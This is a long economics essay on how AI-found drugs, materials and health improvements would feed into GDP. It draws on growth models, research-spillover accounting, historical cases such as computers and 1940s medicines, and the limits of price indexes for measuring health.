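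In the model, a lasting 1% productivity gain in construction raises GDP by 0.135% in the first year and by another 0.11% in the second, as companies put up more buildings. A similar gain in restaurants and hotels adds almost nothing after the first year. Ho and colleagues find broadly the same pattern in American data from 1947 to 2024, although the model doesn't match the size of every effect. Over three years, productivity gains in goods-producing industries raised GDP more than gains in services did, even though goods make up less than a third of the economy.

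The effect also works in reverse, when inputs become more expensive. The average US tariff on imports rose from 2.6% to 13% between January 2025 and January 2026, which raised the price of equipment and building materials. In the model, this lowered GDP growth by an estimated 0.57 percentage points at first and 0.61 a year later. A rise of more than 50% in the price of imported crude oil lowered growth by 0.31 points at first but only 0.07 a year later, because it discouraged investment much less.

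But to get the extra growth, people have to consume less in the early years than they could have, so that companies can build more. In Ho and colleagues' theorem, the sales share already equals the total value of the extra consumption, with later years discounted. The gain in GDP is larger because GDP counts a machine when a company buys it and then counts what the machine helps to produce.

Over decades, a productivity gain in one industry can raise consumption by much more than the industry's sales suggest. *Long-Run Comparative Statics* (Baqaee and Malmberg, 2025) compares economies before and after capital has fully adjusted. World construction sales equal 15.4% of world consumption, but a 1% productivity gain in construction eventually raises consumption by about 0.41%. Machinery sales equal 5.4% of consumption, and a 1% productivity gain there eventually raises consumption by 0.135%.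 Both effects are around two and a half times what sales alone would imply.

A simple economy shows where this comes from. Suppose it makes consumer goods and machines, using the same mix of labour and machines for both, and capital earns a constant share α of income. If machine-making becomes 1% more productive, the economy gets more machines, some of which help to make still more. With a fixed rate of return, the stock of machines eventually rises by 1/(1 − α)%, and the output of consumer goods rises by:

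α/(1 − α)%

Baqaee gives rough US figures of 35% of GDP for capital income and 20% for investment. With α at 0.35, consumption rises by 0.54%. Machine sales are 20% of GDP, or 25% of consumption if people consume the other 80%. The eventual gain is therefore about 2.2 times the 0.25% estimate based on sales. If capital earned only 20% of GDP, the same share that goes to investment, the formula would also give 0.25%. In practice capital earns more than that because investors want compensation for waiting and for risk.

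If the consumer goods industry in this economy becomes 1% more productive, people get 1% more consumer goods, but output rises no further because machines are no cheaper to make. Baqaee and Malmberg allow for many complications omitted here, including shifts in income between labour and capital. But the difference between consumer goods and machines still matters for AI discoveries. A new drug is mostly a consumer good, so it doesn't set off much investment, apart from anything that healthier workers add. A new material can set off more investment if it makes machines and buildings cheaper.

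### What computers did for growth

The computer industry is the best modern example of a small industry that raised growth through its customers. US computer makers produced only around 2% of GDP between 1995 and 2007, but their productivity rose about ninefold, or about 20% a year. Weighted by that 2% share, this added about 0.4 percentage points a year to national productivity growth.

Other companies added to this by buying what the industry made. Quality-adjusted computer prices fell by more than 20% a year on average in the late 1990s, so companies bought far more computing power. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) estimate in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* how much information technology contributed to US labour productivity growth. Their definition includes chips, software and communication equipment as well as computers.

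| Period | Labour productivity growth | Contribution of information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6% a year | 0.8 points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% a year | 1.5 points |
| 2004–2012 | 1.6% a year | 0.6 points |

From 1995 to 2004, a little under half of the 1.5 points came from higher productivity among the companies that made information technology. The rest came from companies across the economy using more of it. Information technology explains about half of the rise in productivity growth after 1995, a large share for such a small group of industries.

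Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) also find that information technology was central to the productivity revival between 1995 and 2000. They find that it contributed less after 2000, when companies under pressure to raise profits were restructuring and cutting costs. Some of that restructuring may have depended on computers bought earlier, in which case growth accounting understates the technology's contribution.

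A new invention may not raise growth quickly. Companies had used computers for decades before 1995, but computers were such a small part of business equipment that even very fast improvement added little to growth. The boost that began around 1995 lasted about ten years. Byrne and colleagues argue that chips kept improving rapidly after 2004, yet the contribution to growth fell back to roughly its pre-1995 level.

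Computers also had unusual advantages. Almost every industry could use them, companies bought them as equipment, and spending on them held up well as they became cheaper. Few drugs have any of these advantages, but some materials might have all three.

### A better battery, from factory to GDP

Suppose battery makers in a country with a GDP of $10 trillion sell $30 billion of batteries a year, or 0.3% of GDP. Carmakers buy $24 billion of these and power companies buy the rest. AI then finds an electrode material that halves the cost of making a battery, and competition forces the battery makers to pass on the whole saving.

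If batteries were 30% of the cost of an electric car, the car is now 15% cheaper to make. Carmakers save $12 billion on the batteries they were already buying, and power companies save $3 billion, for a total of $15 billion, or 0.15% of GDP. Drivers and households may end up with all of that money, but this doesn't add to the total.

People would probably buy more batteries as well. BloombergNEF's surveys show that lithium-ion battery packs became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023, while the quantity sold rose far more than tenfold, so total spending went up. Subsidies and better cars also raised sales, but this looks like an elasticity above one. The table shows how the gain grows under different assumptions, using the same formulas as for drugs, with labour free to move.

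| Assumption | Cost falls by half | Cost falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| People buy no more batteries per unit of other goods | 0.15% | 0.27% |
| Spending on batteries stays at 0.3% of GDP | 0.21% | 0.69% |
| Elasticity of 2 | 0.30% | 2.7% |
| Elasticity of 2, plus long-run investment | 0.5% | 4.7% |

The last row shows a case in which half of the batteries go into business equipment, such as delivery vans and grid storage, and the eventual gain from those batteries is 2.5 times as large, the ratio Baqaee and Malmberg find for machinery. The adjustment is rough because their figure is for consumption and covers machinery as a whole.

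Halving the cost of batteries would be a major achievement for materials science but would barely affect national growth. A 90% fall in cost could eventually raise GDP by almost 5%, which is a lot for an industry that began at 0.3% of the economy. Spread over twenty years, that gain would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Most of it depends on people finding many new uses for batteries as the price falls.

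A room-temperature superconductor would carry electricity without resistance or expensive cooling. American power lines lose about 5% of the electricity they carry, and Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity. Eliminating those losses would save less than 0.1% of GDP, even if the new cables cost nothing. A superconductor could transform the economy only through new products, such as cheap, powerful magnets for medical scanners or fusion reactors. These could be worth a great deal, but nobody can estimate their value from today's electricity sales.

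### How much growth comes from research

In their Epoch AI essay on broad automation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate how much research as a whole has contributed to growth, rather than adding up individual inventions. They start with the official estimate that privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US TFP growth between 1988 and 2022, out of a total of about 0.8. For public research, they use a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens, which attributes around a quarter of TFP growth to it, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research account for 0.4 points, half of TFP growth and about a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in labour productivity. They attribute much of the rest to extra capital, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

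A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. On those numbers, doubling the economy's effective labour would raise output by about 52%, while doubling research would raise it by about 9%. Companies also have a weaker incentive to use AI for research than for ordinary work, because much of the benefit of research goes to others. Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating ordinary work will be worth more than automating research at every stage of AI's development.

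The most obvious weakness in this argument is the 0.2 points for private research, which covers only spillovers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' technical note. A company's return on its own research is counted separately in the accounts, as a return on capital. The Bureau puts that direct contribution at about 0.1 points a year between 1987 and 2023. It varies widely from year to year, and was 0.3 points in both 2023 and 2024, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series. Adding 0.1 to Erdil and Barnett's total gives 0.5 points, or about a quarter of labour productivity growth.

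This also weakens a check they make on their numbers. They note that American companies spend about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on research, and that capital has contributed about five times as much to growth as private research. They take this match as a sign that the 0.2 points is about right. But companies base their research spending on what they expect to earn from it themselves, and the 0.2 points excludes those earnings, so the match may be a coincidence.

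The spillover figure is also only as good as the assumption behind it. The Bureau calculates it as:

contribution to growth = rate of return × increase in the research stock / output

The research stock is the accumulated value of past research, minus depreciation. The Bureau assumes a spillover return of 30% on private research, so if the stock grows each year by an amount equal to 0.67% of output, spillovers add 0.2 percentage points to growth. A 60% return would add 0.4 points. The 30% assumption is reasonable because it is close to the 34% implied by a 2013 study. In that study, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated that research by American companies earned a total return of about 55%, of which the companies themselves got about 21%.

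The return on public research is harder to estimate. The Bureau's note assumes only 10%, although the one broad study it relies on suggests that the return is about as high as for private research. Much public research isn't meant to raise output, and a few successes, such as the military research that led to the internet, probably account for most of the economic benefit. An average over a few decades could easily be too high or too low, depending on whether it includes one of these successes.

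A more serious objection is that growth accounting separates research from the investment it causes. When companies bought computers in the 1990s, the accounts attributed much of the resulting growth to capital, but companies would have bought far fewer computers if researchers hadn't made them so good. The Bureau's note acknowledges this problem. If research raises productivity evenly across the economy, including in machine-making, output eventually rises by 1/(1 − α) times the TFP gain. With α at 0.35, the 0.4 points become about 0.6, or roughly a third of labour productivity growth.

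These corrections make research look considerably more important than Erdil and Barnett's estimate of a fifth, but an increase in ordinary work would still raise output more than the same percentage increase in research. Erdil and Barnett point out that even if research caused all TFP growth, as some influential studies assume, a 1% increase in research would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of a 1% increase in labour.

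### If AI greatly increases the amount of research

Research could have a much larger effect on future growth than its small share of past growth suggests, because AI could increase the amount of research far more than anyone has before. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They argue that once AI's contribution rivals that of people, total research effort will grow so quickly that the world could get a century of technological progress in under ten years.

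Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more research raises output by about 0.12%. The table uses this estimate and the higher one of 0.3%. The second row assumes that the extra research is confined to fields that make up a fifth of the total, and that each field contributes in proportion to its size.

| Increase in research | Output rises, lower estimate | Output rises, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
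| Tenfold in every field | 32% | 100% |
| Tenfold in a fifth of research | 6% | 15% |

A 32% gain over ten years would add almost three percentage points a year to growth. So someone could accept that research caused only a small part of past growth and still expect automated research to cause a boom. These extrapolations go well beyond the data and assume that ten times as much research is possible in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to be less explosive in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development.

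The second row is closer to what a tool for drugs or materials could do, and its lower figure is similar to the 4.7% gain from making a 2% industry ten times as productive. Starting from research instead of sales therefore doesn't remove the size problem. Official productivity figures also show no research boom yet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that US TFP rose by 0.8% in 2025, the same as the long-run average that Erdil and Barnett use.

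### When fields of research speed each other up

These calculations assume a one-time increase in research. The effect could be much greater if each discovery also made the next one easier. Better materials could lead to better chips, which could run more AI researchers, who could find better materials.

In a version of this loop with just one field, let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research. A common model of growth is:

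growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the amount of research, R, stays fixed, growth slows as the level of technology, A, rises. But if AI does the research, and the amount it can do rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). If β is 1 and λ is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. If λ is 1.2 instead, each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%, so growth keeps accelerating.

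*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) extends this idea to a network of fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. The network adds a technological feedback loop, as in the example of materials and chips, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh ideas becoming harder to find. A field whose own loop is too weak can therefore still take part in explosive growth if other fields boost its research enough.

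In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of research in other fields, yet growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so this result is best understood as growth that accelerates until something outside the model limits it.

Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode despite weak links, the slow tasks that limit total output, if AI keeps taking over those tasks quickly enough. This is their main disagreement with Jones and Tonetti, who expect the remaining tasks to hold growth back for much longer.

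Erdil and Barnett doubt that software research can accelerate for long on its own, because it also needs computing power for experiments. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argue that if thinking and experiments in AI research were no easier to substitute for each other than that, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. The elasticity matters less in Davidson and colleagues' model, where progress in hardware and extra spending can provide more computing power.

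The model gives much less support to the idea that a drug-discovery tool could transform the economy by itself. The complete automation of software research drives the simulation's results, and a system that can do that is not a narrow scientific tool. A new cancer drug may save many lives, but it doesn't make the AI that found it better at finding the next one. New materials create a stronger feedback loop, but only if they improve chips, power supplies or laboratory equipment.

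### What a narrow tool would need

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that many industries can use and that keeps improving. Bontadini and colleagues distinguish this from an invention that makes inventing easier. Steam power was a general-purpose technology but did little to speed up research. Hybrid corn gave breeders a method for producing better corn for each locality but was of no use outside farming. Bontadini and colleagues put computing and deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, in both categories.

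An AI system that only designs drugs could produce excellent ones for decades, but as with hybrid corn, the gains would be limited by how much of the economy uses them. To affect growth as computers did, an AI system's discoveries would have to become equipment or materials that most industries buy and that keep improving for a long time. People would also have to spend more on them as they got cheaper. An industry whose productivity grew by 20% a year, as computer makers' did, would have to produce about 5% of GDP to add a full percentage point to growth directly.

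New industries can take a long time to get that big. Steam-engine production reached 4% of British GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology first appeared. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI in general could add as much as one percentage point a year to US productivity growth in the long run, and about 0.3 points in Europe. They expect it to have a faster effect than steam because software is already about 4% of GDP in some economies, and software, research, design and other knowledge production together make up 10% to 15%. A tool that works only on drugs or materials would not start from such a large share of the economy.

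The tool's discoveries could also make research faster in many fields. A material that made chips ten times more efficient could do this, since almost every field uses computing. A narrow tool might find the material, but most of the effect on growth would come from the general-purpose computers that other people built with it. Most new drugs have no comparable use in other industries, so they could raise output far beyond their own sales only by keeping people well enough to work.

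## What better health does to output

A drug that keeps a 45-year-old electrician healthy adds to GDP for as long as she goes on working. Hulten's theorem holds the country's total labour fixed, so this gain is in addition to any gain estimated from the drug industry's sales as a share of GDP.

### How health reaches GDP

Fewer deaths at working age mean more workers, but rich countries don't have many such deaths left to prevent. About 700,000 Americans die between the ages of 25 and 64 each year. If medicine prevented all of these deaths, and two-thirds of the survivors worked for another ten years on average, the country would eventually have about 4.7 million more workers, or 3% of its current workforce.

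People probably lose more working time to illness than to death. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson point out in *Disease and Development in Historical Perspective* that people in poor health miss work, have less energy at work, and may stop working altogether. About 7 million Americans receive federal disability benefits because they are too ill or injured to work. Getting half of them back into jobs would raise the workforce by about 2% without increasing the population, so output per person would rise too.

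Healthy people can also retire later. If careers last forty years, one more year of work from everybody means 2.5% more workers. But people who can work longer don't always choose to. Between 1970 and the late 1990s, men in rich countries were living longer, yet their average retirement age fell by several years, partly because better pensions let them afford to retire earlier.

People who expect to live longer have more reason to stay in school, since they have more years to earn back the cost, and healthy children miss fewer lessons. These effects matter mainly in poor countries, because nearly every child in a rich one already reaches adulthood. People who expect a long retirement also save more. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) cites earlier research in which this extra saving increases the stock of capital, though the saving raises GDP only if it pays for machines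 and buildings at home.

Hospital and nursing-home care is part of GDP, so if a cure makes $100 billion of it unnecessary, GDP falls by that amount until the nurses and care assistants find other jobs. Once they do, people are better off, but GDP is about the same as before, with less care and more of other goods and services.

GDP does not count unpaid care, so it would rise if caregivers spent some of that time in paid work instead. The Alzheimer's Association estimates that Americans give about 18 billion hours of unpaid care a year to people with dementia, which is about 6% of all the hours they work for pay. If a tenth of those caregiving hours went into paid jobs, total paid hours would rise by about 0.6%.

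Better health also merely postpones some spending on care. In 2008 Pieter van Baal and colleagues modelled lifetime medical costs in the Netherlands and found that healthy non-smokers cost more than smokers or obese people, because they lived long enough to need many years of other care.

### More people and longer retirements

Saving lives also makes the population larger, so the same farms and factories have to support more people. Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, set this against the benefits of health in a simple growth model. Suppose a 1% rise in life expectancy makes each worker g% more productive and the population n% larger. Labour earns a share a of national income, capital earns a share b, and land earns the rest. While the capital stock is fixed, income per person changes by this percentage:

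a × g − (1 − a) × n

Once people have saved and built enough to restore the old ratio of capital to output, it has changed by:

[a × g − (1 − a − b) × n] / (1 − b)

In a farming country, labour, capital and land might each earn a third of income, and n might be 1.7. Workers must then become 3.4% more productive to keep income per person steady at first. Even in the long run the figure is 1.7%, because the supply of land is fixed. In an industrial economy land earns a very small share of income, so 1 − a − b is close to zero and the drag from population almost disappears once capital has caught up.

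Longer retirements are a bigger problem for rich countries. A retired person who lives five years longer adds to the population but usually not to the workforce, so GDP per person falls. *Peakspan* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on treatments that prolong life without restoring people's abilities can leave them dependent on others for longer. Governments pay for much of this support through pensions and health care. Brookings' *Demographics and the fiscal challenge* (2026) attributes much of the projected rise in US federal debt to population ageing. Heavy government borrowing can leave less money for private investment.

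### The medicines of the 1940s

Penicillin, the tuberculosis drug streptomycin and the insecticide DDT spread around the world in the 1940s and early 1950s. Average life expectancy in the initially poor countries in Acemoglu and Johnson's sample rose from about 41 years in 1940 to 62 in 1980.

Comparing health with growth across countries wouldn't show how better health affected incomes, because countries that are getting richer can also afford better health care. Acemoglu and Johnson needed to isolate the part of the health improvement that didn't depend on a country's own economy. For each country, they took the death rates from 15 infectious diseases in about 1940 and set each rate to zero from the date when an effective remedy became available worldwide. They call the sum of these rates "predicted mortality". It fell most where more people had been dying of diseases that became treatable,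 and it doesn't depend on how well a country's economy did afterwards.

Countries with a larger fall in predicted mortality gained more life expectancy after 1940. They had not gained more between 1900 and 1940, so the result doesn't seem to reflect an older trend.

The table gives the estimated effect of a 1% rise in life expectancy across 47 countries.

| Outcome | 1940–1980 | 1940–2000 |
|---|---|---|
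| Population | +1.7% | +2.0% |
| Total GDP | +0.3% | +0.4% |
| GDP per person | −1.3% | −1.5% |

The estimated effect on total GDP is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Birth rates didn't fall enough to offset the lower death rates. As a result, many more people shared an economy only slightly larger than it would otherwise have been.

The fall in GDP per person is implausibly large. At this rate, a rise in life expectancy from 40 to 60 years would leave income per person about 40% lower than without it. Acemoglu and Johnson can roughly reproduce their estimate in the growth model, but only if land earns about a third of income and better health barely raises productivity. They also warn that the episode was unique, and that a similar rise in life expectancy today might not increase the population.

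### Were these countries going to grow slowly anyway?

The countries with the least healthy people had the most to gain from the new drugs. Bloom, Canning and Fink (2013), in *Disease and Development Revisited*, argue that this undermines Acemoglu and Johnson's result, because children who are often ill become less productive adults. Countries with poor health in 1940 may have been heading for decades of slow growth with or without the new drugs, and Acemoglu and Johnson would then have wrongly attributed that slow growth to the improvement in health. When Bloom and colleagues add initial health to the equation, predicted mortality no longer has significant power to predict health improvements. Poor initial health and large improvements were so closely correlated that the data can't separate their effects.

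Acemoglu and Johnson (2014), in *Disease and Development*, a reply with the same main title, tried three ways around this problem:

- They controlled for life expectancy in 1900 instead of 1940. The effect of 1% longer life on income per person shrank from −1.3% to −0.1% for 1940–1980, but was still −0.9% for 1940–2000.
- They estimated their critics' own equation with a different statistical method, which gave −1.3% and −1.5%.
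- They assumed that a healthy start helps later growth by even more than studies of individual workers can justify, and removed that effect from the data. For 1940–1980 the estimate was then about −0.3%.

None of these checks found a positive effect. They are good evidence that the new medicines didn't noticeably raise income per person within 60 years, but weaker evidence that the medicines lowered it. The −0.1% estimate has a standard error of 0.4, so the true effect could easily be zero or slightly positive.

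### A gain of 15%, after a long wait

Ashraf, Lester and Weil (2009), in *When Does Improving Health Raise GDP?*, avoid this statistical problem by building a simulation from studies of individuals. They simulate a poor country where life expectancy rises immediately from 40 to 60. In the long run, better health makes each worker about 15% more productive, longer schooling adds 6%, and a more experienced workforce adds 2%. Families take 50 years to adjust how many children they have, and by then the population is more than 40% larger than it would have been.

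Better health lowers GDP per person for roughly the first 30 years, by around 3% or 4% at the worst point. More children survive, so each worker has more dependants to support for about forty years. Capital per worker is also lower, about 10% below its old path after 30 years. In the long run, GDP per person ends up about 15% higher than it would have been.

Total GDP grows much sooner because it includes what the extra people produce. After forty years the simulated population is 36% larger and income per person is about the same, so total GDP is also roughly 36% larger. That is an extra 0.8 percentage points of GDP growth a year. Acemoglu and Johnson's estimate implies that total GDP rises only about 14% for the same improvement in health, although their margin of error easily includes 36%.

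How long GDP per person takes to recover depends on who benefits and how health is measured. In the simulation, people already alive get half the productivity gain that later generations get. If they get the full gain immediately, GDP per person never falls below its old path. If health is instead measured by years of disability, the long-run gain is about half as large and GDP per person takes about 50 years to recover.

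In his comments on *When Does Improving Health Raise GDP?*, Bleakley (2008) sees the appeal of this middle ground, since earlier estimates ranged from extremely positive to substantially negative. But he doubts that anyone can predict the effect so precisely.

Eliminating a single disease does much less. Ashraf and colleagues find that eradicating malaria in a typical sub-Saharan country would raise GDP per person by only about 2% in the long run. It would lower GDP per person at first, because malaria mainly affects young children, who need years of food and schooling before they earn anything. Eradicating tuberculosis would raise GDP per person even in the short run, because tuberculosis mostly affects working-age adults.

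### Rich countries with ageing populations

Land matters little to output in rich countries, and most of the deaths that medicine could still prevent there come late in life, so the effect of better health on output depends mainly on whether older people can and do keep working.

*The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth* (Maestas, Mullen and Powell, 2023) compares American states that aged at different speeds. When the share of people aged 60 and over rose by a tenth, for example from 20% to 22%, GDP per person fell by 5.5%. Between 1980 and 2010, ageing took 0.3 percentage points a year off growth in GDP per person. A third of the loss came from slower growth in employment and the rest from slower growth in labour productivity. Persuading people to retire later might therefore not recover all of it.

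A newer and much more optimistic study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott finds that lower birth rates, and the ageing that follows, have raised GDP per person and left total GDP roughly unchanged, according to *老龄化未必拖累经济* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界. When workers become scarce, companies replace them with technology. If that is right, the workers whom medicine keeps in the labour force would add less to GDP than you would expect from their number, because companies would otherwise have automated some of their jobs.

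Older people seem to work more as their health improves. Economists at the IMF (2025) find that healthier ageing raises participation in the labour force, extends working lives and makes people more productive. Park and Shin, in *Global Aging and Growth*, find that higher participation often makes up for labour shortages, especially in countries with long life expectancy and a well-educated population.

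In an IMF scenario, governments close about a quarter of the gap between countries in older people's physical and mental abilities over forty years. Retirement ages also rise with life expectancy, and many more women take paid work. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the three policies together could recover three-quarters of the economic losses from ageing, with the gains split roughly evenly between them. Better health alone would then recover about a quarter of the losses. A quarter of the American loss that Maestas and colleagues estimate is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

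### Slowing ageing by one year

Researchers may learn to slow ageing itself instead of curing diseases one by one. Silver Linings, an online simulation of the American economy, estimates what that would be worth. Raiany Romanni-Klein developed it with a team of economists while she was scholar-in-residence at the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), according to AFAR's *Scholar-in-Residence Raiany Romanni-Klein, PhD, launches interactive Silverlinings.bio tool*. AFAR has an interest in large estimates because the tool calculates the return on ageing research, which the charity funds.

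In the simulation, the near-term gain from slowing brain ageing by one year is $364 billion a year, a little over 1% of US GDP. The simulation assumes that about 70% of labour productivity depends on the brain, and that the fall in earnings after the age of about 55 is mostly due to biological ageing. Both assumptions raise the estimate. Some people in their sixties earn less because they choose to work fewer hours, and they wouldn't necessarily work more if their brains were healthier.

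In the simulation, quadrupling the supply of organs for life-saving transplants lowers GDP per person by $317, because the patients live longer but, by assumption, don't become more productive. Most people would still want the transplants. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* values an extra year of life expectancy at 4% to 5% of GDP a year, but that is its value to the people who live longer, and most of it would never appear in output.

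### Two cures that save the same number of years

In a hypothetical country about the size of the United States, with 340 million people and 160 million workers, doctors start using two new drugs. One cures a disease that kills people at 45, and each survivor lives another 30 years. The other cures a disease that kills people at 82, and each survivor lives another five. Each drug adds a million years of life for every year doctors use it.

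Suppose the younger survivors work for 15 of their 30 extra years, and 2% of the older survivors have jobs. The lower rows of the table show the results once the numbers stabilize, assuming capital grows in line with the workforce.

| | Cure at 45 | Cure at 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented each year | 33,000 | 200,000 |
| Extra years of life per survivor | 30 | 5 |
| Extra people alive | 1 million | 1 million |
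| Extra workers | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Change in GDP | +0.31% | +0.01% |
| Change in GDP per person | +0.02% | −0.28% |

The cure at 45 raises GDP 25 times as much as the cure at 82, but it takes 20 years to reach its full effect, so it adds less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. It hardly changes GDP per person, because about half of the extra people are working at any time, much the same share as in the rest of the population.

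Illness before death could change the comparison. If the first disease also kept 300,000 living patients out of work, curing them would add another 0.19% to GDP and almost as much to GDP per person. If the second disease were dementia, a cure could have a similar effect by letting 300,000 relatives who care for patients return to work. So a drug for people over 80 can raise output, but mostly through their younger carers.

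### How much health could add, and how quickly

An optimistic case for the United States combines several of these gains.

| Change | Increase in paid work |
|---|---|
| Half of deaths between 25 and 64 prevented | 1.5% |
| Half of people on disability benefits back at work | 2% |
| Everyone retires two years later | 5% |
| A tenth of unpaid dementia care replaced by paid work | 0.6% |
| Total | about 9% |

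If capital keeps pace, GDP ends up about 9% higher, more than six times the 1.4% gain from doubling productivity in a drug industry that makes up 2% of GDP. But it would take decades for better drugs to arrive and for the survivors to work the extra years. Spread over 30 years, the gain adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, roughly as much as ageing has been subtracting, according to Maestas and colleagues. More than half of the gain comes from later retirement, which depends on pension rules and employers as well as on medicine.

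A treatment that kept everyone fit for work until 85 could add much more, though nobody has yet shown that any drug can slow human ageing by even one year. If people worked for 60 years instead of 40, the workforce would grow by about half. Unless the treatment also brought people back from retirement, this would take 20 years, because only one year's worth of people reaches 65 each year. Growth would be about two percentage points higher during those 20 years and would then return to its old rate.

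## What GDP leaves out when health improves

The cure for people who would have died at 82 adds a million years of life every year but only about 0.01% to GDP. GDP includes what people pay for the drug and what anyone produces after going back to work, but not the extra years of life or the gap between what the drug is worth to patients and what it costs them.

### One drug from patent to generic

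Economists define consumer surplus as the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. A patient who would have paid $8,000 for a year's treatment and gets it for $5,000 has a surplus of $3,000.

Suppose a new heart drug could help two million people, and the most they would pay for it is spread evenly from almost nothing to $10,000 a year. A year's supply costs $100 to make. While the patent lasts, the company charges $5,000 a year, and the million patients willing to pay that much buy it. When the patent expires, a few companies start selling generic copies, and many more join them later.

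| Stage | Price per year | Patients | Annual sales | Consumer surplus | Real output added since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patented | $5,000 | 1.00m | $5.0bn | $2.5bn | $5.0bn |
| A few generics | $2,000 | 1.60m | $3.2bn | $6.4bn | $7.1bn |
| Many generics | $100 | 1.98m | $0.2bn | $9.8bn | $7.5bn |

Sales fall by 96% while the number of patients almost doubles, so current sales don't show how widely the drug is used.

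The last column shows the effect on real GDP if statisticians track the price correctly. Chain-weighting values extra patients at roughly the average of the old and new prices. When the price falls from $5,000 to $2,000, the 600,000 new patients add about $3,500 each, or $2.1 billion. The next price drop adds $0.4 billion. Shrinking dollar sales don't reduce real GDP, because the price index falls with them.

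Making the drug uses $0.2 billion of labour and materials that would otherwise have made something else, so real GDP is $7.3 billion higher than without the drug, leaving research costs aside. Patients' surplus is $9.8 billion, which is $2.5 billion more. The difference is the surplus that the first million patients had at launch. GDP omits it because statisticians had no earlier price for the drug and could only count it at what people paid.

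This result depends on treating the generic as the same drug. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does treat brand-name and generic drugs as equivalent (Cutler, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020, *A Satellite Account for Health in the United States*). If it treated them as unrelated products, the price index would not record the fall in price, and measured drug output would drop by 96% even as more people got the medicine.

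GDP also measures the drug's benefit well in this example because nobody values the drug at more than twice its launch price. If it saved lives and the first million patients valued it at an average of $50,000 each, they would get $45 billion a year more in value than they paid, and real GDP would include none of that gain.

### A free wonder drug

Adair Turner (2025), a former chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, takes the point further in a Project Syndicate op-ed, *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*. He imagines that by 2070 AI has helped to produce a drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health, and that automated factories powered by cheap fusion make it at very little cost. Turner says the drug would count for "almost nothing" in global GDP, and he generalizes: "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP."

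He is right about GDP in current dollars, where a product with no sales has no weight. But if people at first spent 5% of their income on the wonder drug, its launch would raise real GDP by about 5%. With a correct price index, that gain would remain after the price collapsed, though further improvements would then add very little.

If the drug were free from the first day, Turner's claim would hold even with a perfect conventional index, because nobody would ever have paid for it. "Almost nothing" is a fair description of the drug's own sales but a poor forecast of its effect on the economy, because the drug could still affect GDP indirectly. People in perfect health could work for decades longer, and hospitals and nursing homes would lose most of their business.

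### Two centuries of lamplight

Light is the best-documented case of a price index going wrong. Candles, oil lamps and bulbs all provide light, so economists can track the price of light itself through every change of technology. William Nordhaus did this in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He measured how much light each device gave, in some cases with his own meter, and calculated the price of 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a 100-watt incandescent bulb gives in 40 minutes.

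In 1992 prices, that much light cost about $4.30 in 1800, when it came from tallow candles, and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. Earning it took a worker more than five hours in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992.

Conventional price indexes missed nearly all of the improvement in lighting. They tracked the price of candles, then kerosene, then electricity, and linked in each new product without adjusting for how much more light it gave for the money. Nordhaus estimated that they overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

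A thousandfold error over 192 years is about 3.6% a year. But light takes up only around 1% of spending, so the error lowers measured growth by less than 0.04 percentage points a year and leaves measured living standards about 7% too low after two centuries. That is a large error for one product, but too small to notice in annual growth rates. Coey suggests asking how many other industries AI will change in the way that technology changed lighting. If it changes a few, measured GDP growth will be slightly too low, and if it changes most of them, the figures will be badly wrong.

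### How statisticians measure health care

Health care makes up about 17% of US GDP, much more than lighting, and its output is harder to define. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks hospitals, doctors and other providers what they would charge in different years for the same billed services, such as those for a heart attack patient with a particular kind of insurance. Dividing total spending by the resulting price index gives real output.

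Cutler and colleagues use heart disease to show where this goes wrong. Suppose surgeons develop an operation that lets patients live longer. If the operation gets its own billing category, statisticians link it into the price index in a way that leaves the index unchanged. If it shares a category with an older operation, the index rises or falls with the difference in price. Neither method accounts for the extra years of life.

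If a new pill replaces an operation and works just as well for less money, the saving doesn't show up as higher productivity. The national accounts treat drugs and hospital care as separate industries, so the switch looks like a change in what patients prefer to buy.

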